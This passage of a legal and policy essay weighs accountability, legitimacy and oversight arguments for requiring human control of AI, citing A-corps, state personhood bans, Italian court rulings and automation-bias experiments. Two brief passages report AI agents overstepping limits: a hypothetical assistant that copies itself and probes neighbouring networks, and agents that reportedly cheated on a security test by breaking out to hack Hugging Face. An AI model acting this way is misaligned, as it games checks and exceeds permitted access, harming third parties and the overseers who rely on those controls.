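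The safety measure could be two employees who watch the software and can stop it, or a second program that blocks dangerous commands. A solvent owner who is liable for the harm has reason to choose whichever prevents it more cheaply. The human-control condition would require the employees even if the second program worked just as well at half the price.

### The A-corp: one legal body for many AI instances

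All of this assumes that victims know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story in which they would not. A man lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was behind the one that approved the connection.

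Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links each thing an AI does to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI instances into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did the harm. They use a pair of twins to show why thick identity is needed. If everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change Betty's behaviour.

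They think thin identity is necessary but not sufficient, because owners cannot monitor everything their agents do. Holding only the owner liable would be like a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart responsible for an employee's murderous rampage, but not the employee.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, and its owners would have to identify themselves. The owners would give a managing AI a cryptographic key, without which no act would legally count as the A-corp's. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission before making a payment, and investigators could later trace the payment to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its AIs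 had acted without authority.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's property. An AI needs resources such as money and computing power to achieve any goal, and the A-corp would hold them. An order to pay damages would leave the managing AI with fewer resources, so it would have reason to avoid causing harm and to share its key only with AIs that had the same goals. An A-corp that chose badly would tend to lose its assets and disappear. The argument assumes that the AI responds to incentives, but does not require it to be conscious.

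However, Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability by default, so the owners could normally lose only what they had invested. If the company in the $10 million example were an A-corp, the managing AI would have no more than $50,000 to protect, and the safety measure would be worth only $2,000 a year to it. An AI with a single task might have even less reason to protect the money, since it would have no use for it once the task was done.

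Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could still hold owners liable if they had been negligent themselves or had put too little money into the A-corp. They would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Kalantry doubts that victims can count on courts to hold the owners of an AI person liable, since courts so rarely do this with the owners of companies. Requiring every A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would be more dependable.

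With such a rule, an A-corp could satisfy much of the accountability argument. Victims would have an identifiable defendant with money, and investigators would have a record of who authorised what. But Arbel and colleagues designed it to operate without continuous human oversight. Its human owner must be known to the authorities and stands to lose money, but does not have to direct it. Under proposals for companies without human members, there would be no human owner either.

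### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out personhood for AI by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists Tennessee and counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Some of the bills also declare that AI cannot be conscious.

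It is unclear whether Tennessee's bill has become law. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that it was awaiting the governor's signature in late April, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending at the end of June. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill seems to have stalled. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April.

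Representative Maynard said he sponsored the Oklahoma bill for the sake of accountability. He told Kiowa County Press that if AI is declared not to be a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*).

Legislators in Idaho and Utah gave other reasons. Kalantry read the legislative history and questioned a sponsor or supporter in each state. Senator Tammy Nichols of Idaho replied that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator. In Utah, Representative Brooks had told colleagues that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Kalantry concludes that both states define a person by genetics, which is also how they justify treating embryos as persons. But both bans let companies remain legal persons even though they have no genes, and Kalantry thinks this inconsistency makes the laws look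 arbitrary. She also opposes personhood for AI, but because of what it would do to victims.

Accountability would be a more consistent reason for distinguishing companies from AI systems. A legislator could say that companies usually have assets and people who stand to lose by their misconduct, while AI systems have neither. But then only companies that have both ought to be exempt. According to BillTrack50, Oklahoma's bill would preserve the status of every corporation already recognised by law. It would not stop such a corporation from handing all its decisions to software and keeping only $50,000 in the bank.

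The bans also do little to help a victim work out whom to sue, because they rule out the software as a defendant without making anyone else liable. Kalantry describes a California law that bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law stops a company from using its own lack of control as a defence, without requiring the state to decide what an AI system is.

The Regulatory Review objects that none of the bans or pending bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review, and suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. This requirement would not weaken accountability, since the bans would apply in the meantime. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that has gone to court on behalf of chimpanzees, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

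### Control, or only someone who can pay

When money can compensate for a loss, the accountability argument requires a solvent party who is liable. The owner of the delivery robots or her insurer can be that party, even if neither can stop a robot.

Explaining an accident requires somebody to keep records, understand them and face a penalty for withholding them. But an engineer who reads the logs a week later can explain the accident without having had the power to prevent it.

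Punishment comes closest to requiring human control. Most people would think it wrong to imprison someone for an event she could not have influenced. If the law must always be able to blame a person for a serious harm, some person must have had a real choice at some stage. But that choice may have come early, when a manager decided to release the system, whereas the human-control condition requires people who can correct and stop it while it runs. The law also does not find a culprit for every fatal accident, and sometimes the family receives compensation although nobody has committed a crime.

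The argument for human control becomes stronger as the possible harm grows. An insurer can pay $10 million, but no owner or insurer could pay for a cyberattack that cost $10 trillion, and money cannot bring back the dead. Liability also deters less than it should, because an owner with $4 million can lose no more than that and so can ignore any harm beyond it. The law then has to prevent the harm, because it cannot rely on compensation afterwards.

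Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in a scheme that Farrar describes, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They name the four groups after animals, as medieval English law might have done. A harmless system with an owner, such as MyCity, is a Pomeranian, and the owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. A system that drives a car is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation even though it has an owner. Harmless systems without owners are foxes, which people largely tolerate. Dangerous systems that nobody answers for are wolves, which medieval communities set out to eliminate.

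Farrar illustrates the wolves with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But those agents had a well-known owner that could afford to pay, and its liability did not prevent the break-in.

Such cases are a reason to demand prevention, which could come from human control, automatic safeguards or a ban on the most dangerous systems. On its own, the accountability argument supports the more modest rule that nobody may run an AI system unless an identifiable party can pay for the harm it is likely to do and has a duty to explain that harm. To justify requiring human control, its defenders need evidence that people prevent disasters other safeguards would miss, or a reason why victims are owed someone to blame as well as someone to pay.

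## The legitimacy argument: people must exercise power over people

Imagine that in 1950 a Dutch husband lawfully refused his wife the permission she still needed to buy a shop. He was right that the shop was a bad investment, he explained this to her, and he made up any income she lost because of his refusal. She could still object that the decision was not his to make.

Step 2 of the argument for human control holds that only people may rightfully exercise power over people, so machines may not. Suppose software correctly turns down a woman's claim for a disability pension. A statute permits the refusal, an official can explain it, and an insurer would have paid her if it had been wrong. The accountability argument gives her no ground for complaint, but the legitimacy argument may, because it denies that the software had any right to decide.

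The comparison with the husband is limited because the wife could have run her own affairs, whereas claimants cannot all rule on their own pensions. Since somebody else has to decide, defenders of step 2 must explain why the decision-maker has to be human. They appeal to democracy, dignity or reciprocity, which would rule out different uses of AI.

### A chain from voters to officials

If all public authority belongs to the people, anyone who uses it must be able to show how it passed from the people to them. German constitutional lawyers call this connection a chain of legitimation. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) explains that an act of government should ideally have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy comes from a statute. An official who interferes with someone's freedom or property must be carrying out what parliament has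 decided. Personal legitimacy comes from an appointment. Voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the government, and the government consents to the official's appointment.

Applied to the pension software, the argument runs:

1. Public power is rightful only if it comes from the people.
2. It comes from the people only if there is a statute behind the decision and an appointment behind whoever decides.
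3. Nobody can appoint software to an office.
4. Therefore software cannot rightfully exercise public power.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a minister can select a program, put it into service and withdraw it, which looks much like appointing and dismissing someone. Huck (2026) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law* that an administrative decision binds citizens only if a human being takes responsibility for it. He accepts that a language model could produce the same legal argument as an official, word for word, but holds that it cannot take responsibility because it cannot acknowledge an obligation. In his view, an official who signs the model's draft without examining it does not solve the problem, because the reasons in the draft are not her own.

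German law is less strict than Huck. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits fully automated decisions if a legal provision allows them and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. This is compatible with the chain if the software is a tool for carrying out a choice that parliament has already made, as when a program multiplies years of contributions by a fixed rate.

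But when the statute leaves a choice, whoever makes it brings values to it. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. Claude was very hesitant to push someone off a bridge or give up a patient who would otherwise survive, while the other three models were willing to do both. A pension office that let a model exercise its discretion would therefore adopt moral leanings that no voter approved and that depend on which supplier the office chose. The office could reduce the problem by writing tighter rules, but that would also reduce its discretion.

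### The Italian teachers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, faced these questions in a judgment of April 2019. The education ministry had recruited teachers under a school reform law and let an algorithm assign them to their workplaces. Nicotra and Varone (2019) report that the dispute was mainly about this automatic assignment. The court approved of automation for large numbers of standardised applications that call for no discretion. But, as Desantis (2019) explains in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, it treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form, so the people concerned and the judge had to be able to know its rule. The ministry had not met that condition, and the teachers won.

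A regional court in Rome took a stricter view in May. In T.A.R. Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), a case about transfers of serving teachers, the judges objected that without a statement of reasons, neither the person affected nor a court could follow the steps that led to the decision. The lack of reasons undermined the constitutional right to a defence.

Some of the transferred teachers were sent to areas they had not asked for or had listed only as a last resort. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) rejected the ministry's appeal in a case about the same transfers. Nobody could work out how the algorithm had allocated the posts, and the court considered that enough to invalidate the procedure. It also saw no reason in principle to bar algorithms from discretionary decisions, provided the authority that held the power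 could check the results and the decision remained its own.

Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, groups the court's conditions under three principles:

- Transparency: people must be able to find out that an algorithm was used and understand its rule.
- Non-exclusivity: a human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it.
- Non-discrimination: the authority must prevent the algorithm from treating people unequally on grounds such as ethnic origin or health.

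These conditions are less strict than step 2. A ministry could let software assign ten thousand teachers to their posts and meet the second principle by giving an official the power to reverse any assignment, even if she never looked at most of them. The ministry lost both cases because its algorithm was opaque, and a published rule could have fixed that without putting a person in charge of each decision.

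### Judgment by someone who can understand

Suppose a man loses his unemployment benefit because he missed an appointment. He writes that his daughter died that week. A program classifies the message as "bereavement, valid reason" and restores the payment. The result is right, but some people would say the state has still failed him, because nobody has taken in what he wrote.

The dignity version of the legitimacy argument starts from the premise that the state must treat each person as an individual and never merely as an object. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, links this premise to Kant and to a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down hijacked planes with passengers aboard. The second premise is that treating someone as an individual in a serious matter means understanding what the matter means to them.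 The third is that a machine cannot understand this, however well it sorts the facts. If all three are true, the man had a right to a human decision.

Many governments have endorsed some version of this right. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose AI guidelines call for human review of important decisions and give the reviewer the final say. But a government might support human review simply because it expects machines to make mistakes, so the list is weak evidence that people everywhere accept the dignity version. Shany (2023) studies how advocates have justified the right and compares their justifications with those used for earlier human rights.

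Huq doubts that a human decision is always the more dignified one. A welfare claimant may have a few minutes with a tired official who lists her failings aloud and may dislike her. She might prefer a program that does not judge her character. Huq mentions people who find a therapy chatbot easier to talk to for that reason. His point weakens the second premise, since not everyone wants to be understood by a stranger. It does not show that claimants in general would rather deal with software, which would need a survey.

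Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, favours automation but is closer to the dignity version. He fears a "crisis in human care" if people can no longer reach an official who listens to them and acknowledges their predicament. He would therefore keep opportunities for human contact within an automated administration. This separates listening from deciding, so the grieving father could speak to a sympathetic official while software ruled on his benefit. A defender of the dignity version would accept this only if the official could change the result. Otherwise the official would be in the same position as the caseworker whose queries always came back unchanged.

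The third premise may also become harder to defend. If a future AI system could understand grief, the dignity version would no longer exclude it.

### A judge who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues against machine judges on grounds meant to hold however much machines improve. The argument starts from the equality of citizens in a democracy. Equals may judge one another only if those who decide are themselves exposed to decisions of the same kind, so that the parties could in principle change places, a condition the paper calls role-reversibility. A juror who votes to convict a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be tried herself. On this view, a machine should not be a judge because it cannot be a defendant, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person.

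They regard the criminal jury as the clearest example, although they do not claim that anyone invented juries for this reason. They also say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, which ties the legitimacy of AI judges to the dispute over legal personhood for AI. A court could perhaps fine an A-corp, the company run by AIs that Arbel and colleagues propose. But losing computing power to a fine is not much like going to prison, so an AI judge would still not be exposed to the punishment it imposed on a human thief.

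Ordinary courts are also a problem for the theory. A wealthy judge who rules on evictions will almost certainly never face one. If role-reversibility requires only that the law would treat her the same way as the tenant, it allows judges who have no idea what eviction is like. If it requires that she run a real risk of eviction, it disqualifies many human judges too.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For instance, being subject to the law may restrain a judge who is tempted to treat defendants harshly, but a system without that temptation would not need the restraint. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that one of these ends is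 mercy, which role-reversibility makes easier and which cannot be automated even in principle.

A program could reduce every tenth defendant's sentence, or the sentences of defendants who are dying. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can answer that mercy means sparing someone out of fellow feeling when one could have punished them, and that a program that reduces dying defendants' sentences is only applying a rule. But Huq points out that, by definition, nobody can demand mercy, which makes it a poor basis for a right.

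### Human presence as a source of legitimacy

A government could respond to any of these arguments simply by putting a person's name at the bottom of each letter. In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) suspected that the European Union was heading this way. She examined three EU policy documents from 2018 and 2019, working backwards from their proposed remedy, human oversight, to the problem it was supposed to solve.

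She found that the drafters wrote about AI systems as independent agents that make decisions and threaten human autonomy. They hardly mentioned the people who build, buy and install the systems. They described humans mainly as an abstract overseer who would notice and correct the machine's mistakes. They did not discuss whether overseers can do this or what expertise they would need, although research had long found that people are unreliable monitors of machines.

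Koulu concludes that the preference for human control must have another source. Lawyers recognise only humans, or organisations they treat as human, as capable of making a legal decision. A human overseer therefore makes an automated decision look like a proper one. Humans may be "'in the loop' to provide legitimacy", she writes, whether or not they can control anything. Policymakers can then use the overseer to justify more automation, while officials end up approving decisions without scrutinising them.

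Koulu's evidence is the wording of three documents, which cannot establish what their drafters believed or how oversight works in practice. But she identifies a real difficulty for the legitimacy argument. If people accept a decision because a human signed it, a government gains little by giving that person real control over the decision. Koulu would rather lawyers examine the institutions that introduce these systems, and the existing imbalances of power, than rely on a heroic overseer.

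### The case for letting machines decide

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the effects on society as a whole. He finds that none supports a general right.

Huq takes seriously the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official noticed the error. Huq replies that a right to human review would be open to everyone, including people the system had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Some of them would persuade the reviewer and receive money that could have gone to a needier applicant. Reviewers would also make new mistakes, and Huq expects human review to increase the total number of errors in many settings. He would put the effort into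 improving the system for everyone.

Huq argues that people build reasons into a system when they choose its purpose, data and tests. The state also does many things without explaining them, such as refusing to hear an appeal. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require sound data and respect for due process, privacy and equality.

Huq acknowledges limits to his position. He would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element, which excludes many court cases from his argument. In a footnote, he also considers the claim that a state is legitimate only if citizens personally take part in its legal processes. He does not find it compelling, but admits he may not have a complete answer, because his evidence about existing law cannot refute a basic claim about what makes a state legitimate. Defenders of step 2 make the same kind of claim.

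Coglianese disputes the democratic version on democratic grounds, arguing that automated systems can follow a statute more faithfully than human officials as long as their designers answer to the public and follow the statute. Thousands of officials may apply even a clear statute, and some are lazy, biased or corrupt, whereas a program does not take bribes. A program also needs a goal precise enough to express in mathematics, so legislators would have to say more clearly what they want. He also thinks opacity does not necessarily make such systems illegitimate. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but she does not have to explain how it works.

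The thermometer is a good comparison for a system that measures something, but a weaker one for a system that decides how to respond. The inspector reads the temperature and then chooses between a warning and a fine. If software makes that choice as well, checking its accuracy is not enough, because there may be no correct answer to check it against. Coglianese's proviso about designers is also hard to meet when a private supplier builds the system. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq, he suggests that public preferences may in time shift towards AI decisions.

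In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes assessing judges by the quality of their written opinions and ignoring the process that produced them. He argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and engineers can protect it from hackers.

A skilled advocate can write persuasively for the wrong side, so persuasiveness is an imperfect test of correctness. Volokh can reply that we have no better test for human judges in hard cases. The larger gap is that passing the test doesn't confer authority. A law student who won the competition against every judge in the country would still have no power to send anyone to prison until someone appointed her. Volokh's test can show that a candidate is good enough for the office, but he and defenders of step 2 disagree about whether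 the people may give the office to a machine.

### A tribunal that makes fewer mistakes

Suppose a country's pension tribunal hears 10,000 appeals a year and its human judges decide 900 of them wrongly. An automated tribunal would decide 300 wrongly, and would give written reasons that claimants understand more easily and that lawyers prefer when they do not know the source. Nobody can yet say how realistic this is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find the research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole so fragmented that it is hard to tell what is known. The example is still useful because Langford (2020) asks critics of automated justice to weigh machine failure against human failure, and this is the comparison least favourable to their position.

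A supporter of the reciprocity version must reject the AI tribunal because it will never need a pension. Keeping the human judges then means 600 more wrong decisions a year, and some of the people affected will not receive money the law entitles them to. A supporter could argue that equality among citizens justifies these errors, but that is easier to argue for a murder trial than for a dispute about contribution records.

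A supporter of the dignity version has more options, because the state could let claimants choose a human judge or the software. If 2,000 of them chose a judge, the judges would get 180 of those cases wrong and the software would get 240 of the remaining 8,000 wrong, for a total of 420 errors a year. That is 120 more than under full automation, and all the additional errors would arise in cases where the claimant had accepted the higher risk. Some would be undeserved awards, paid for by taxpayers who had no part in that choice.

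Under the democratic version, the tribunal's legitimacy depends largely on how the country sets it up. Parliament could authorise it by statute, publish its rules, make a minister answer for it and keep the power to abolish it. The people would then control the tribunal as an institution, though no appointed person would decide individual cases. Huck and Coglianese disagree about whether the tribunal can be legitimate without such a person.

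The obvious compromise is for software to draft each decision and a human judge to sign it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a similar plan in Nevada, under which a program drafts rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee revises or signs the draft. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

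If the judges in the pension tribunal sign almost everything, the country keeps most of the 600 correct decisions it gained, but the judges contribute little besides their names. If they form their own view of each case and follow it, the decisions are theirs, but many of the old errors may come back. Judges could avoid both problems only if they overruled the software mainly when it was wrong.

The country might also ask whether citizens care who decides. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money by doing a tedious task and paid 30% of it as tax, which went to charities on a list of ten. By default, chance determined which charity received the money. Participants were willing to pay for a vote on it, and they paid more for a vote with more influence. Most of them believed, correctly, that others would choose charities they also found acceptable, and Engel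 concludes that they wanted the vote mainly to send the money where they wanted, rather than for the sake of self-government. If people feel the same about courts, many would accept the more accurate tribunal. A defender of step 2 could reply that acceptance doesn't make authority legitimate, since many wives in 1950 accepted their husbands' authority.

### Banks, employers and other private deciders

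The democratic version of the argument applies to a company that exercises power on the state's behalf. Engel notes that German law allows this if there is an explicit justification, such as the company's superior expertise. The argument also bears on companies that supply the state with AI. Huck observes that German authorities run most of their AI on American platforms, which he believes endangers their ability to reconstruct the reasons for their own decisions. The democratic version does not apply to a bank that refuses a loan, because the bank is deciding what to do with its own money and does not claim to act for the people.

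The dignity version of the argument extends further into the private sector. An employer who lets software dismiss a worker after twenty years may harm her as much as a benefits office could, and she wants someone to understand her situation just as much. Article 22 of the GDPR accordingly covers private bodies as well as many public ones. Huq confines his analysis to the state, partly because American law in this area mostly does. Role-reversibility is harder to extend to private bodies because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson derive it from the equality of citizens who govern themselves, and a bank's customers do not govern the bank.

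How much power a lender's software has over applicants depends largely on whether they can go elsewhere. Someone turned down by one bank can try another if banks judge applicants differently, but if every bank relies on the same score, a low score shuts her out of borrowing almost as effectively as a law would, although no parliament passed it. This is a reason to treat the agency that calculates the score more like a public authority. Huq shares the concern about such concentrations of power, but he doubts that individuals can correct them by demanding human decisions one at a time, and suggests breaking them up directly.

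Many AI systems do not exercise authority over anyone. A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian injures him but does not rule on his rights, and a program that sorts parcels gives no orders to the people who receive them. The human-control condition would still apply to both. Its defenders cannot appeal to legitimacy in such cases, so they have to show that human control prevents accidents or helps the victims.

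## Whether human overseers catch errors

Human control can prevent an accident only if somebody notices that a system is going wrong and intervenes effectively. Step 3 of the argument assumes that people can do this. Legislators who require human oversight usually assume it too, but Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that they had little evidence for it.

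Green read 41 laws, official guidelines and similar documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term.

He then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that officials' discretion often makes things worse. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. When American judges overrule programs that estimate a defendant's risk, they frequently do so to detain people whom the program recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's recommendation also sometimes lead people to trust it more when it is wrong.

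Green's second complaint is that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk-assessment program called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that the program can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

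Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His evidence therefore counts against oversight by the caseworker who confirms 300 decisions a day, and much less against oversight by a council that can withdraw the software. It also doesn't refute the view that only people may rightfully decide, however many mistakes they make.

### Automation bias and its opposite

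Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she confirms the software's refusal even though the applicant's file contradicts it. She makes an error of omission if she fails to act on a problem because the software did not flag it.

Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in Indonesia in 2021, its automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, attributes the pilots' lapse to the way attention fades when people watch a machine that nearly always works.

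A more accurate machine can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the benefits software makes 30 mistakes in 300 decisions a day and the caseworker catches 60% of them, so 12 get through. A new version makes only 3 mistakes, but she now trusts it and catches 20%, so on average 2.4 get through. Applicants are much better off, but she now corrects fewer than one mistake a day on average, down from 18.

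People can also err by distrusting a machine that is right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Researchers measuring automation bias have to separate it from ignorance, since a person may accept a machine's wrong answer because she doesn't know the right one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers record her judgment before she sees the machine's, then count the cases in which she switches from a right answer to the machine's wrong one.

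### Experiments on people who check AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online, to check emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules on what counts as a company's emissions.

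Some participants had to correct every figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer than the others did. People who had expressed scepticism about AI a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts did. The chance of a bonus made no consistent difference. The participants were not experts, the bonus was only 75 pence, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Even so, the results are a concern for the benefits office. Its caseworkers can easily spot a mistyped income, but the errors that matter most to applicants may be misunderstandings of the rules.

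Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

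Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than doctors whose advice had none. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it did not measure how either group would have done without ChatGPT.

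*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the group with the extra information 7.6 percentage points higher.

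The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small. The doctors reasoned better because ratings from three other AI models alerted them when to be suspicious, and this would stop working if all the models made the same mistake.

Kahn and colleagues found that future army officers were harder to mislead than civilians. They gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy the same task that 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries had done three years earlier. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

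Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups also failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, perhaps because they were confident in their first answer. The cadets had more training in both AI and military decisions, but the experiment cannot establish that this caused the difference. It also did not test errors of omission.

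In another experiment, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The experts caught 55% of ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. They rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's.

Green was right that people do not catch errors reliably, but they often catch some, and how many depends heavily on the kind of error and the help they get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A legislator cannot take a catch rate from one of these experiments and apply it to a hospital or a benefits office. Real errors are usually rarer than planted ones, which makes them easier to miss, but a doctor in practice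 can re-examine the patient or ask a colleague. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks or theory and rarely studying what overseers do at work.

Oversight may also become harder as AI improves. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that people may struggle to oversee systems that surpass their own abilities in many areas.

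### Twenty seconds for a military target

The best-known example of hasty approval comes from the war in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published anonymous intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to suggest people as targets. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving it. The army disputed the magazine's account of how it used the program.

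Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". Relying on a later *Washington Post* article, they attribute the danger to the confidence levels commanders accepted, meaning how sure the system had to be before the army acted on its suggestion. The officer's testimony is evidence that some approvals took about twenty seconds, but it doesn't show how common these were.

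The two accounts imply different remedies. If officers were rushing, more time might have helped them catch errors. But if commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, an officer could spend an hour on a target, apply the rule correctly and still approve a strike on the wrong person. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when soldiers are under standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not the person at the screen.

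### The person nearest the accident

A human operator can take the blame when a system over which she had little control fails. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator can allow a faulty system to stay in use.

Htin applies the idea to a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car misclassified a pedestrian and killed her. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

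The driver could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that usually drove itself without trouble, a boring job that people do badly. Blaming only her overlooks the people who designed that job and decided that one employee was enough protection.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software's suppliers blamed the officers, and the police chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

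According to Step 3, human control secures accountability, but in these cases the presence of a human helped more powerful people avoid it. Prosecutors can charge the human in the loop even if she lacked what she needed to do the job well. Social workers who use risk predictions face a similar problem. Htin observes that they take the blame for ignoring the data if they overrule the program and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they go along with it.

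### Moving oversight up to the institution

Green would still have governments supervise algorithms, but mainly through institutions rather than individual officials. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable at all. If the agency plans to rely on officials to catch errors, it would also need evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

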